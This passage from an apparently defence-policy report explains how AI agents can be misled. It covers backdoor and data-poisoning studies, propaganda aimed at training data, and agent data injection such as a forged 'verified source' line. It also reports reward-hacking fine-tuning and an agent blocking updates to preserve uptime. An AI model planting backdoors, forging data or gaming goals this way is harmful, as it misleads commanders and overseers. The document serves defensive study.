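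To measure the attack's success, the researchers gave each model 300 text openings with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity measures how surprising each token is, given the ones before it, so it is low for fluent text and high for gibberish. An increase of more than 50 meant visibly worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of all four sizes ended with increases above 200. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

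In a separate experiment, the team planted a backdoor in an existing model with 6.9 billion weights, which made the model switch from English to German after a trigger. Its scores on common benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point, so a buyer would not have found the backdoor with standard tests.

Gibberish is one of the less dangerous things a backdoor could produce. If an enemy got the trigger into the remarks field of the drone's record, the agent might fail to summarise it, but the staff would see that something was wrong. A fluent, false assessment would be far worse, and the experiment did not try to produce one. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found behaviours such as writing insecure code harder to plant. The largest model tested was much smaller than leading commercial models, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that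 turns a model into an assistant.

The study's fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to the risks a defence ministry should worry about. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight open model from Meta to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the whole set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

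### Why a count matters more than a percentage

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models are safer because the attacker has to plant more text. The poisoned documents in the experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives the following comparison:

| Model size (weights) | Training text (tokens) | Documents needed to reach 0.1% | Share that 250 documents make up |
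|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

For the largest model, the attacker needs about 600 times fewer documents than the old assumption implied. A defender also has to judge filters differently. If a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 25,000, compared with 15.5 million if the attack needed 155,000.

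Spot checks can also miss poisoned data. If 90 of a contractor's 100,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, an inspector who reads 1,000 examples at random has about a 40% chance of seeing none of them, and might not recognise a poisoned example even after reading it.

It is still unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for much larger models. Anthropic also argues that getting the documents into the training data is harder for an attacker than writing enough of them. It considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", since the attacker has to choose the documents first and the defender can inspect both the data and the model afterwards. A buyer who can't inspect the data or the model gains little from that advantage.

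### When clean data activates the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can turn an apparently harmless set of poisoned examples into a working backdoor.

In the main experiment, researchers told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and the copy never answered in German, even when a question mentioned Michael. But when they mixed the same lists with 100,000 others, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not produce the effect.

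Numbers can carry a preference for German, which fits earlier research showing that a model trained on another model's output can pick up the other model's habits from unrelated content if both started with the same weights. Clean data can also activate poison without this kind of transfer. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 pictures of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". A small image classifier trained on these read 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. After the team added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, the share rose to 60.5%. In principle, a mark on a vehicle could mislead a drone's recognition software in the same way.

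The researchers' explanation is that the name Michael and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training can link German to either. It mostly links German to the task, the more prominent feature, so the habit doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the habit, which makes the name the better predictor of German.

They express this in a formula:

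L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here L is the share of the habit that appears when the trigger is present, p is the number of poisoned examples, and n is the number of clean ones. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c express how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind (q = 1) reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%. The formula is a simplification, and it doesn't explain why one model learned the habit from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

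In another experiment, on more harmful behaviour, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant cheating to satisfy a grading script, each under an instruction to do so. Under the same instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning they conflicted with its developers' intentions, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of the examples were poisoned, the figure rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction it was 4.5%, so a tester who didn't use the special instruction would not have noticed the change.

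These results fit those of Souly and colleagues better than they first appear to. That team always mixed its poisoned documents with plenty of clean text, which probably provided the contrast that the first set of number lists lacked.

Approving training data batch by batch is risky for a military agent. Suppose a contractor delivers 5,000 sample supply messages, all from one depot. Testers fine-tune a trial model on them, find nothing wrong and approve the batch. Engineers then add 100,000 genuine messages from other depots, and the model trained on the combined set misbehaves whenever the first depot's name appears. Testers should therefore examine the model trained on the final mixture, using prompts that contain the names, headings and formats peculiar to each batch. Clarke's team used only small models and poisoned data they had made themselves, and did not test pretraining, so nobody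 knows how often this would happen by accident or in a large commercial model.

### What the Pravda network has achieved

Outside the laboratory, the best-known suspected attempt to influence AI models is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. A French government agency exposed more than 190 of its sites in February 2024, and the network published over 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on building a multilingual model. The sites are so awkward for people to read that researchers suspect they are intended for software. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, named this tactic "LLM grooming".

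The articles could reach a chatbot's users through the model's training data or through a live web search the chatbot runs to answer a question. Developers can block a website from live searches within minutes, but removing what a model has learned is much harder.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, DFRLab, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. This is a tiny part of an archive that adds roughly two billion pages a month, but it is far more than 250.

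DFRLab could not establish whether any model had learned from these pages. It tested whether a model could complete an article from memory when given the opening. The largest suitable model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on data up to December 2023, before most Pravda articles were published. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. It could not reproduce material from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive contained nearly 10,000 pages from one Doppelgänger site.

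DFRLab's conclusion that propaganda has "already" compromised training data is therefore plausible for RT but unproven for Pravda. A model that recites an article when given its opening does not necessarily repeat the article's claims to a user who asks about Ukraine. The 250-document result also does not apply directly, because the trigger rarely appeared in ordinary web text, so little of that text contradicted what the model had learned about it. Many other articles about Ukraine can contradict the propaganda.

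There is more evidence about live searches than about training data, although early reports often confused the two. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard wrote that Pravda was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data" (quoted in Meduza, 2025), but many people took the report as proof of poisoned training.

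Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. Of 416 answers from four chatbots to 13 questions, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning. The citations came mostly from Microsoft's Copilot and almost entirely in reply to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as false. Their sample was small, so 5% is only a rough estimate.

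The largest recent study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. About 35% of the answers in Russian cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced, compared with just under 10% of those in English and 4% of those in Latvian. Pravda accounted for 1% of these citations, and most of the others were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The citations appeared most often in answers on well-documented topics, so a lack of better sources can't be the main reason for them. The study attributes the pattern mainly to how the assistants choose their sources. The answers were generally factual, but the assistants rarely told readers that a source belonged to a state.

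An agent on a closed network can't retrieve Pravda pages, but it keeps whatever its model learned in training. An agent that searches open sources can also retrieve the pages, and searching in the enemy's language may return much more of the enemy's state media. Intelligence analysts often want to read that material, provided the agent cites the source. Nobody has yet shown that Pravda changed a model's weights in a way that would mislead a headquarters, but it publishes millions of articles a year and could easily supply 25,000 poisoned ones.

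### Vetting, recording and filtering the data

The first defence is to train only on trusted sources. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other websites under EU sanctions from its training data. They believe they were the first to filter out Russian propaganda in this way. This takes little effort and removes the most obvious material.

A blocklist of propaganda websites can't catch the same claims on other sites. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported Russian propaganda. A blocklist missed most of the marked results because mainstream sites also carried such material. The best AI model tested as a filter had an F1 score of 0.73. This score combines the share of propaganda a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, so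 73% on both would give 0.73. Smaller models often misclassified articles about a propaganda claim as endorsing it. If a ministry used such a filter on its intelligence archive, it might delete reports that exposed enemy propaganda.

Attackers can also alter trusted sources. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can poison a page after the curators choose it and before a developer downloads it.

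When inspectors approve a file, software can store the file's hash in a signed record. Checking the file against that hash will reveal any later change, but not any poisoning the inspectors missed.

The training data record should show who supplied each batch, who labelled it, and which models were trained on it. If investigators later discover that a contractor was working for the enemy, they can then find every model that used the contractor's examples instead of having to suspect all models. Commercial developers seldom give customers this much detail about pretraining, so a ministry can normally keep full records only for its own fine-tuning data.

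Filters that read the content can also miss poisoned data that looks harmless. The 5,000 number lists in Clarke's experiment contained no German words or anything else suspicious. The researchers suggest removing features that identify a batch's source, such as special templates or tags, before mixing batches. They have not tested this, and it could be awkward for military messages, which often need the unit's name.

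### Searching a finished model for backdoors

Governments take data poisoning seriously as a threat, and the Lieber Institute's legal discussion also covers it as a possible weapon. IARPA ran its TrojAI research programme from 2020 to find backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026) reports the programme's final results.

TrojAI's teams settled on two methods:

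- Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights, without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when the defender has similar clean models for comparison. In large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint.
- Trigger inversion works backwards. Software searches for an input that reliably forces the model into one particular answer, since such an input may be the trigger. This was arguably the more successful method, but it needs much more computing power, and a language model has an enormous number of possible inputs.

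In one round with language models, where the backdoors worked more than 95% of the time, the best detectors of four teams separated clean models from backdoored ones perfectly. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on a small group of models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was close to random guessing. In an earlier round, with models that answered questions about a text, weaker backdoors had made little difference to detection.

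An unreliable backdoor may still be useful to an enemy. If an agent checks the sky over a bridge every few minutes, a trigger that hides an aircraft one time in three could be worth planting, and it might be harder to find than a reliable one.

Detectors can also raise false alarms by mistaking "natural trojans", which are shortcuts a model has learned by accident, for planted backdoors. For example, a model may associate cows with grass because most pictures of cows show both. These false alarms are sometimes useful, because an enemy could exploit the shortcuts too.

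Detectors built for images often failed on text, and many depended heavily on the settings developers had used in training. Combining detectors from different teams gave better results than combining several from one team. Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion weights, advanced reasoning models and AI agents among the areas that TrojAI did not cover properly. A military agent built on a leading commercial model would fall into all three categories.

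The buyer may not be able to run the detectors. Kristopher Reese, who managed the programme, told AFCEA that the researchers assumed they had access to a model's weights. Companies that sell closed models usually keep the weights secret, so a buyer can only ask the model questions and read its answers.

### Retraining, comparison and trust

A backdoor that has been detected must still be removed. DFRLab writes that the only remedy for harmful training data is to retrain the whole model, which is extremely expensive. In Souly's experiments, however, further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor from pretraining and nearly eliminated the one that made Meta's model answer harmful requests. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 examples of correct behaviour reduced the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

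Those 100 examples taught the model to answer German questions in English, the opposite of the planted habit, but a defender usually doesn't know what the habit is. Earlier research found that backdoors are more likely to survive in larger models, and TrojAI's teams could not remove one with certainty without damaging the model. Clarke's results also suggest that engineers should find and remove the poisoned examples before they retrain, because mixing more clean data into the same set could strengthen the backdoor.

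A headquarters can also give the same record to two models from different suppliers. If one labels the vehicle at the bridge a launcher and the other labels it a crane lorry, a person should look at the film. This comparison doesn't require access to either model's weights, but it has to continue while the agents are in service, because the trigger may appear only then. The two models may share a fault if both were trained on Common Crawl, and the comparison could then miss it. Running a second model on every record also roughly doubles the computing needed, so a headquarters might reserve it for reports that could lead to a strike.

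A ministry has to trust its supplier for much of what it cannot check. Reese and colleagues warn that no single organisation can fully vet the public data and ready-made models that developers rely on, and that insiders with legitimate access can plant a backdoor more easily than outsiders. A buyer can inspect the weights of an open model, but anyone could have altered the copy before the buyer downloaded it. With a closed model, the buyer has to trust what the company says about its data, its staff and every later update. The Pentagon could reduce this dependence by requiring suppliers to let a government laboratory test the weights, keep records of their training data and announce each change to a model. Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated team or certification body test models before critical use, but Hegseth's goal of fielding new models within 30 days of their release would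 leave very little time for this.

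## Experiments on false data fed to working agents

An agent whose model has no backdoor can still go wrong because of the text it reads while working. It reads the remarks in the drone's record the same way it reads its orders.

### Why a language model has no internal boundaries

When an officer asks about the bridge, the agent's software builds one long text from the developer's standing rules, the officer's question, descriptions of the available tools, and every record those tools have returned so far. The model receives the text as a single sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers put markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too. Training teaches the model to give some parts more weight than others, and it usually does, but its design doesn't guarantee that it will.

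Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker typed database commands into a web form and the database carried them out. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the contents of a form as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued that this fix isn't available for language models, because for them "there is only ever 'next token'". David C doubts that developers will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises them to limit the damage with ordinary software that restricts what an agent can do.

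An agent also needs a way to separate the parts of its data that come from different writers. In the drone's record, the database fills in the record number, filing time and source, while the sender writes the remarks. An ordinary program keeps these apart by looking up each field by name. A language model receives them as adjacent text and has to infer from how the text looks which parts the database wrote.

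### Planted orders and forged facts

Suppose an enemy can write only the remarks. The enemy could plant an instruction there, such as one to send the secret intercept to an outside address. In an agent data injection, the enemy instead writes text that imitates something the system itself produces, such as a source label, a record number or a tool's reply. The agent continues the officer's task, but uses forged facts.

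Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, express the difference in symbols. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, which always enters through U. The sign ≈ means that the model responds in almost the same way to both sides:

- Planted instruction: (I, T, U + A) ≈ (I + A, T, U)
- Agent data injection: (I, T, U + A) ≈ (I, T + A, U)

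Most defences guard the boundary around I, so they have little effect on text that crosses from U into T.

The forgery works because language models recognize structure by resemblance. Databases use punctuation to mark where one field ends and the next begins. A conventional program follows exact rules and treats an imitation of that punctuation inside the remarks as ordinary text. Choi's team found that a language model may treat even an inexact imitation as a real field boundary.

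### What the July 2026 study found

The team, based mainly at Seoul National University, first attacked products that people already use. A forged product review could make three web-browsing agents (Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser) click a button of the attacker's choice, such as "Buy Now", while they were summarising reviews. Three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI) ran a harmful command because a forged label named a project's maintainer as its author. They also accepted a malicious change to a program after reading a forged tool reply that showed harmless code. OpenAI's Atlas browser resisted the button attack because it gives each button a random identifier that an attacker can't easily predict.

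Several of these products asked the user for approval first, but that didn't help. Claude in Chrome named the website but not the button it was about to click. Claude Code explained that the maintainer had suggested the command, but the attacker had forged that suggestion. A commander who approves an option because of the agent's explanation could be misled in much the same way.

Next, the researchers tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on questions such as who had written a comment. When the records were in JSON, a common data format, the models returned the forged value in 31% to 43% of attacks. With web pages, they did so in 33% to 100%. In the JSON tests, forgeries that formed a complete record worked much better than incomplete ones, which succeeded in 12% to 20% of attacks.

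The last experiment used AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks involving email, chat, banking and travel. An agent built on GPT-5.2 faced 935 existing attacks with planted instructions and 108 new ones with forged data. With no added defence, 0.2% of the planted instructions succeeded, compared with 49.1% of the forgeries. The team then added one defence at a time:

| Defence | How it works | Forgeries that succeeded |
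|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's training | 49.1% |
| Input filter | Looks for suspicious text before the agent's model reads it | 50.0% |
| Output checker | Asks another model whether an action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| Planning first | Fixes the steps before the agent reads any data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable code to the name of each genuine field | 28.7% |
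| Separate planner and reader | Keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the steps | 25.0% |
| Separate planner and reader, with origin tracking | Also labels each value with its source | 23.1% |
| Rules on actions | Blocks actions that break a written policy | 22.2% |
| Strict origin tracking | Also labels results that depend only indirectly on untrusted data | 0% |

The input filter missed all 108 forgeries. The output checker found little wrong because the agent was still doing what the user had asked. It referred 14 attacks to a human but gave the right reason for only one, so a reviewer would probably have looked in the wrong place. Ordinary origin tracking did little better than separation alone because a software bug dropped some of the labels.

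Strict tracking stopped every forgery but also much of the agent's useful work. Without an attack, the agent completed 86.5% of its tasks when undefended and 36.5% under strict tracking. Random field names and rules on actions reduced completion far less, to 83.3% and 81.4%.

The 0.2% figure for planted instructions is probably too reassuring, since it comes from one model and attacks that were already public. *INFUSE*, a larger benchmark from October 2026, tested 19 models with more than 41,000 attacks. It found that a substantial fraction succeeded and that more capable models were not necessarily safer. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, also cites research in which attackers who adapted to particular defences bypassed twelve recent ones.

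The forgery results have limits too. The models Choi tested date from late 2025, and the attackers knew how the agent's data was laid out. An enemy might find the layout of a military database harder to learn than that of a public website, although a captured terminal would reveal it. The test data consisted of emails, files, code comments and web pages, with no sensor tracks or intelligence reports. Track messages with fixed fields probably leave less room for forgery than emails, but a patrol's written report is much like an email. A defence ministry would have to test forgeries of both track messages and written reports on its own systems.

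A later benchmark from Amazon, *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), supports the same conclusion with different attacks. In one case, a buyer's evidence in a dispute cites a false refund policy, so the agent pays too much when it settles the dispute. Across 90 cases and five models, attacks like this succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence and 15.4% of the time with rules on which tools the agent could use. The rules made little difference because the agent normally used the expected tools and only the values were wrong.

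False claims don't always mislead models, however. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) cites an experiment in which planted comments saying that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models reviewing it. Those models could examine the code itself, whereas an agent reading a report about a bridge usually can't see the bridge.

### A forged "verified source" line

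Suppose a headquarters keeps reports from army patrols and from a public tip line in the same database. The database adds a "verified source" field to every report, containing the patrol's name if the report arrived over a patrol's radio and "none" if it was a tip. An officer tells an agent to use only verified reports about a bridge.

The enemy sends a tip that the bridge is clear. The tip's remarks end with a line that imitates the database's verification field and names a real patrol. The database correctly stores that line as part of the remarks and has "none" in the real field, so an ordinary search for verified reports would skip the tip.

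The agent, however, receives the record as text containing two lines that both seem to state the source. It may rely on the wrong one, or mistake the forged line for the start of a separate report, and tell the officer that a patrol found the bridge clear. The order to trust only verified reports doesn't protect the agent, because it makes the agent look for the label that the enemy forged.

The headquarters can take the source from the channel instead of the text:

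1. The patrol's radio signs each report with its private key. The tip line has no such key.
2. The gateway that receives the report checks the signature and writes the source field. Senders can't write to this field, whatever they put in the remarks.
3. An ordinary program selects the reports whose source field names a patrol, and passes only those to the agent.
4. The commander's screen shows the source from the database field, not from the agent's summary.

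The third step matters most because the database had the right value all along, and a reliable field helps little if the model has to pick it out of the text.

Suppose the enemy sends 20 forged tips in a week and the agent accepts 40% of them, roughly the rate in the JSON tests. Eight false reports then reach the commander as verified. If a program instead selects reports by their source field, no forged tips get through unless the enemy has stolen a patrol's key. The program also filters out genuine warnings from villagers, so somebody has to review the tips separately.

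Sometimes the agent has to read patrol reports and tips together, for example to compare them. Random field names can help here because the forger doesn't know the genuine field's current name. They reduced successful forgeries in the JSON tests to between 0% and 3%. They worked less well in the office tasks, where the agent often had to process a whole list, such as when adding up all the transactions in an account. The agent included the forged entry even though its field names were wrong. An agent that counts launcher sightings could make the same mistake, so it would be safer to let an ordinary program do the counting.

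### How a forgery gets into memory

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so agents save notes for later. If the agent in the example writes "patrol reports bridge clear", the note leaves out the original remarks and the field containing "none", so the agent has nothing to check the note against when it reads it again.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness. Agents treat their own notes as trusted knowledge, and current systems have no robust way to record where a note came from. The team attacked the memories of two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, and succeeded about 50% of the time on average. Some attacks contained no instructions, only invented facts that looked worth remembering. Repeating a claim can also help an attacker, because software that summarizes a long history tends to treat repeated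 claims as important. Five differently worded tips that the bridge is clear may therefore survive a summary that would drop a single tip.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a text planted once, in the result of a tool call, changed what an agent did later in a sequence of up to 60 simulated office tasks. The experiment covered five memory systems that store information in different ways, for example as extracted facts or as linked notes. All five were vulnerable, but to very different degrees. The planted texts were instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how often a forged fact would last as long.

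The team also distinguished two ways the text could return. Sometimes the agent retrieved the original note. In other cases it had acted on the note and saved a new one about what it had done, so deleting the original would no longer have been enough. A staff that discovers the forged tip has to delete the database record, the agent's note about it, and any later notes based on that one. This is feasible only if every note includes the number of the record it came from.

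### How other agents pass it on

In *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents had to work out where an object had ended up after several people moved it. Each agent saw only some of the moves, but together they had enough information. When all five were honest, 72.5% of the groups reached a correct majority, compared with 14.2% when one important witness lied.

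A second witness had seen the final move and reported it truthfully both times. The other agents mentioned the two accounts about equally often, but endorsed the false one in about 71% of their statements and the true one in about 25%. Many of the agents that had heard both accounts still voted for the wrong place or said they didn't know.

In a further test with GPT-5.5, the witness made one statement and then left. When the statement contained no information, 78% of the groups found the right answer, but when it was false, only 31% did. Honest agents kept repeating the false account to one another after the witness had left.

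The researchers also added three observers who had no first-hand evidence but could join the discussion. This reduced wrong majorities by 90%, but it also reduced correct majorities, because the groups more often ended without an answer. That tradeoff could be good before a strike but bad if the supply column has to cross the bridge within the hour.

The stories were invented ones about objects in boxes, and the false witness lied on purpose. At a headquarters, a search agent could have the same effect by unknowingly passing on the forged tip. The result also qualifies the earlier finding that slanted views faded along a chain when later agents had their own evidence. That evidence helps only if it covers the disputed fact. A logistics agent with no data of its own about the bridge can't correct a false report about it and could repeat the error in the supply plan.

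### Marking text and training models

The easiest defence is to mark untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the developer's instructions. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* reports that this method, called spotlighting, cut the success rate of planted instructions from over 50% to below 2% in a 2024 test. An attacker who learns a fixed marking scheme can imitate it, so the marks should change. Spotlighting is meant to keep the model from obeying untrusted text, but it does not keep the model from accepting the text's claims as true.

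Developers also train models to follow the user and ignore instructions in the data. Models trained this way complete almost as many tasks, and the training is the most likely reason why so few planted instructions succeeded in Choi's office tests. The same training could in principle cover forged labels, as Choi and colleagues suggest, but they did not test this.

Removing suspicious punctuation from untrusted text is less promising. It stopped nearly all the JSON forgeries, but the models' accuracy on genuine records fell from 81–85% to 68–72%, because web addresses and file names need punctuation. It might also corrupt grid references and times in a patrol report.

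### Separating the planner from the reader

A stronger defence keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Debenedetti and colleagues built the best-known version, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains how it works. Suppose an officer asks for the latest sightings at the bridge and wants them sent to brigade headquarters:

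1. A planning model reads only the officer's request and writes a short program: search the reports, extract each vehicle's type and location, and send the list to brigade.
2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out these steps.
3. When a step requires reading a report, the interpreter gives the text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels the value with its source and checks a written policy before using it in the next step.

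Planted text can't add a step to the plan, because the planner never receives it. But the reading model can still return "bridge clear" from the forged tip, and the interpreter will send that to brigade if the policy allows it. This explains why a quarter of the forgeries got through when the system used separation without policies.

The design also limits an agent's ability to adapt to what it finds, which is one of the main reasons for using agents. An ordinary agent can notice a gap in the drone reports and request radar data, but a planner that can't see the reports has to anticipate the gap. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tested this kind of planning with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planner wrote about 40 branches per task to cover possible situations, compared with about four in the AgentDojo tasks. Even so,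 the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading models without this protection. Attackers could no longer add new actions, but a misleading screen could still steer the agent into the wrong branch.

Dongol analyses a simpler rule, which takes away an agent's risky tools before the agent reads anything untrusted. A computer-checked proof shows that, under stated assumptions, planted instructions then cannot make the agent leak information it would otherwise have kept. However, an agent that loses its sending tool can't pass on a warning it has just read. The proof covers leaks and does not show whether the warning is true.

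### Tracking the origin of each value

Origin tracking is meant to preserve more of the agent's abilities. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted. If the planner reads untrusted text, FIDES treats everything the planner does afterwards as untrusted, and a policy program can block actions such as sending email. To avoid this, FIDES can store the text in a sealed variable, which the planner passes on without reading.

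With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the version of AgentDojo used for the test. The attacks were all planted instructions. Its extra machinery reduced completed tasks by about 6% when the policies were switched off. Both results come from office tasks run on models that are now old.

A good policy specifies which sources may supply each part of an action. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of paying an invoice, where the amount may come from the invoice but the recipient must come from the user. In the bridge example, a vehicle's location may come from a report, but the officer's order must determine which headquarters receives the message. This rule would prevent a planted instruction from redirecting the message. Protecting against the forged tip requires another rule, that only a patrol's report can support the claim that the bridge is clear.

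Labels also accumulate, because a summary of thirty reports carries the labels of all thirty. One public tip can therefore make the whole summary untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion". If an officer must then approve every use of the summary, the officer will soon approve without looking. One remedy is to summarise patrol reports and tips separately, but then neither summary can include comparisons between them.

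### Fixed formats between agents

Costa's team also uses software to restrict the reading model's answer to a set form, such as a yes or no, a number, or one item from a list. A yes or no can't contain a planted instruction, so the planner can use it with less risk, though the answer can still be wrong.

A headquarters could apply the same idea to messages between agents. The search agent would send the orchestrator a form with the vehicle type, location, time of observation, degree of certainty and record number. An ordinary program would fill in the source from the database. The orchestrator would then receive the word "probable" but not any text planted in the remarks, and two messages about one sighting would have the same record number.

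The form also leaves out anything its designers didn't think of. For example, it has no field for recording that a launcher wobbles in the wind. Each message should therefore link to the original footage so that a person can watch it before anyone fires.

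## Limits on what agents may do, in allied guidance and at US Army Cyber Command

Labels and fixed formats limit what false data can do once an agent has read it. A headquarters also has to decide which jobs to give an agent and how much it may do without asking anyone. The main allied advice on this is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May, a day after NSA did.

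### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". In the sentence before, they advise against "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems", a looser limit that would still allow narrow access to a secret database. Much of the document also deals with dangerous actions, such as deleting critical records, so the agencies probably expect some organisations to go further than they advise and want to limit the damage.

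The guidance seems to cover armed forces. Its scope section names government, critical infrastructure and industry, and neither mentions nor exempts armed forces. The introduction says that agents already operate in defence, and NSA (2026) encouraged organisations "in the defense sector" to adopt the measures. But the guidance is advice and doesn't bind commanders.

Taken literally, the allied guidance rules out Agent Network, because scanning secret intelligence to offer a commander options is sensitive and not low-risk. The Pentagon, which NSA is part of, launched the programme eight weeks after NSA published the guidance.

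### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the dangers into five groups. The military examples here are hypothetical, though several adapt the agencies' own office scenarios.

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. To save time, a headquarters lets its supply agent edit movement orders as well as read them. An intruder who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can now redirect a convoy, and the log will show only a trusted agent doing its job.
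- Design and configuration risks come from how engineers set the system up. Suppose the software checks permissions only when an agent starts. An officer leaves the bridge operation at noon, but the agent that started for that officer at 06:00 can still read the operation's files in the evening.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. The agencies mention an agent that blocks security updates because restarting would reduce the time a system is running. An agent told to keep outdated tracks off the common operating picture might put new times on old tracks instead of looking for new sightings.
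- Structural risks come from the connections between agents. Jamming delays the drone reports, so the search agent keeps retrying until it has used up the available computing power. The summary agent fills the gap with a guess, and a planning agent treats the guess as a sighting.
- Accountability risks concern what investigators can find out afterwards. After a strike on the crane lorry, they learn that one agent chose the sources, another summarised them and a third ranked the options. Each kept its own partial log, and nobody can tell where the word "probable" disappeared.

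The agencies recommend keeping thorough logs but admit that such logs can be huge, repetitive and hard to search. A headquarters that recorded everything its agents did could still struggle to find an important step.

### A separate identity and a short-lived credential

Under the guidance, every agent has its own identity and cryptographic keys that no other agent shares. The organisation keeps a register of approved agents, regularly compares it with the agents actually running, and refuses any key that isn't in the register. For a portal like GenAI.mil, that comparison would take a lot of work, but it would reveal the idle agents.

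Access then follows least privilege, which means giving each user or agent only the access its present task needs. The agencies also want credentials that expire when the job is done, in place of permanent passwords. At the bridge, this might work as follows:

1. At 06:50 an officer asks the search agent for sightings near the bridge.
2. The agent proves its identity with its own key and requests access for this task.
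3. An access service issues a credential that lets the agent read the drone reports and the engineers' log for that area, but not change them, for ten minutes.
4. The gateway checks each request against the current rules, as zero trust requires.
5. At 07:00 the credential expires.

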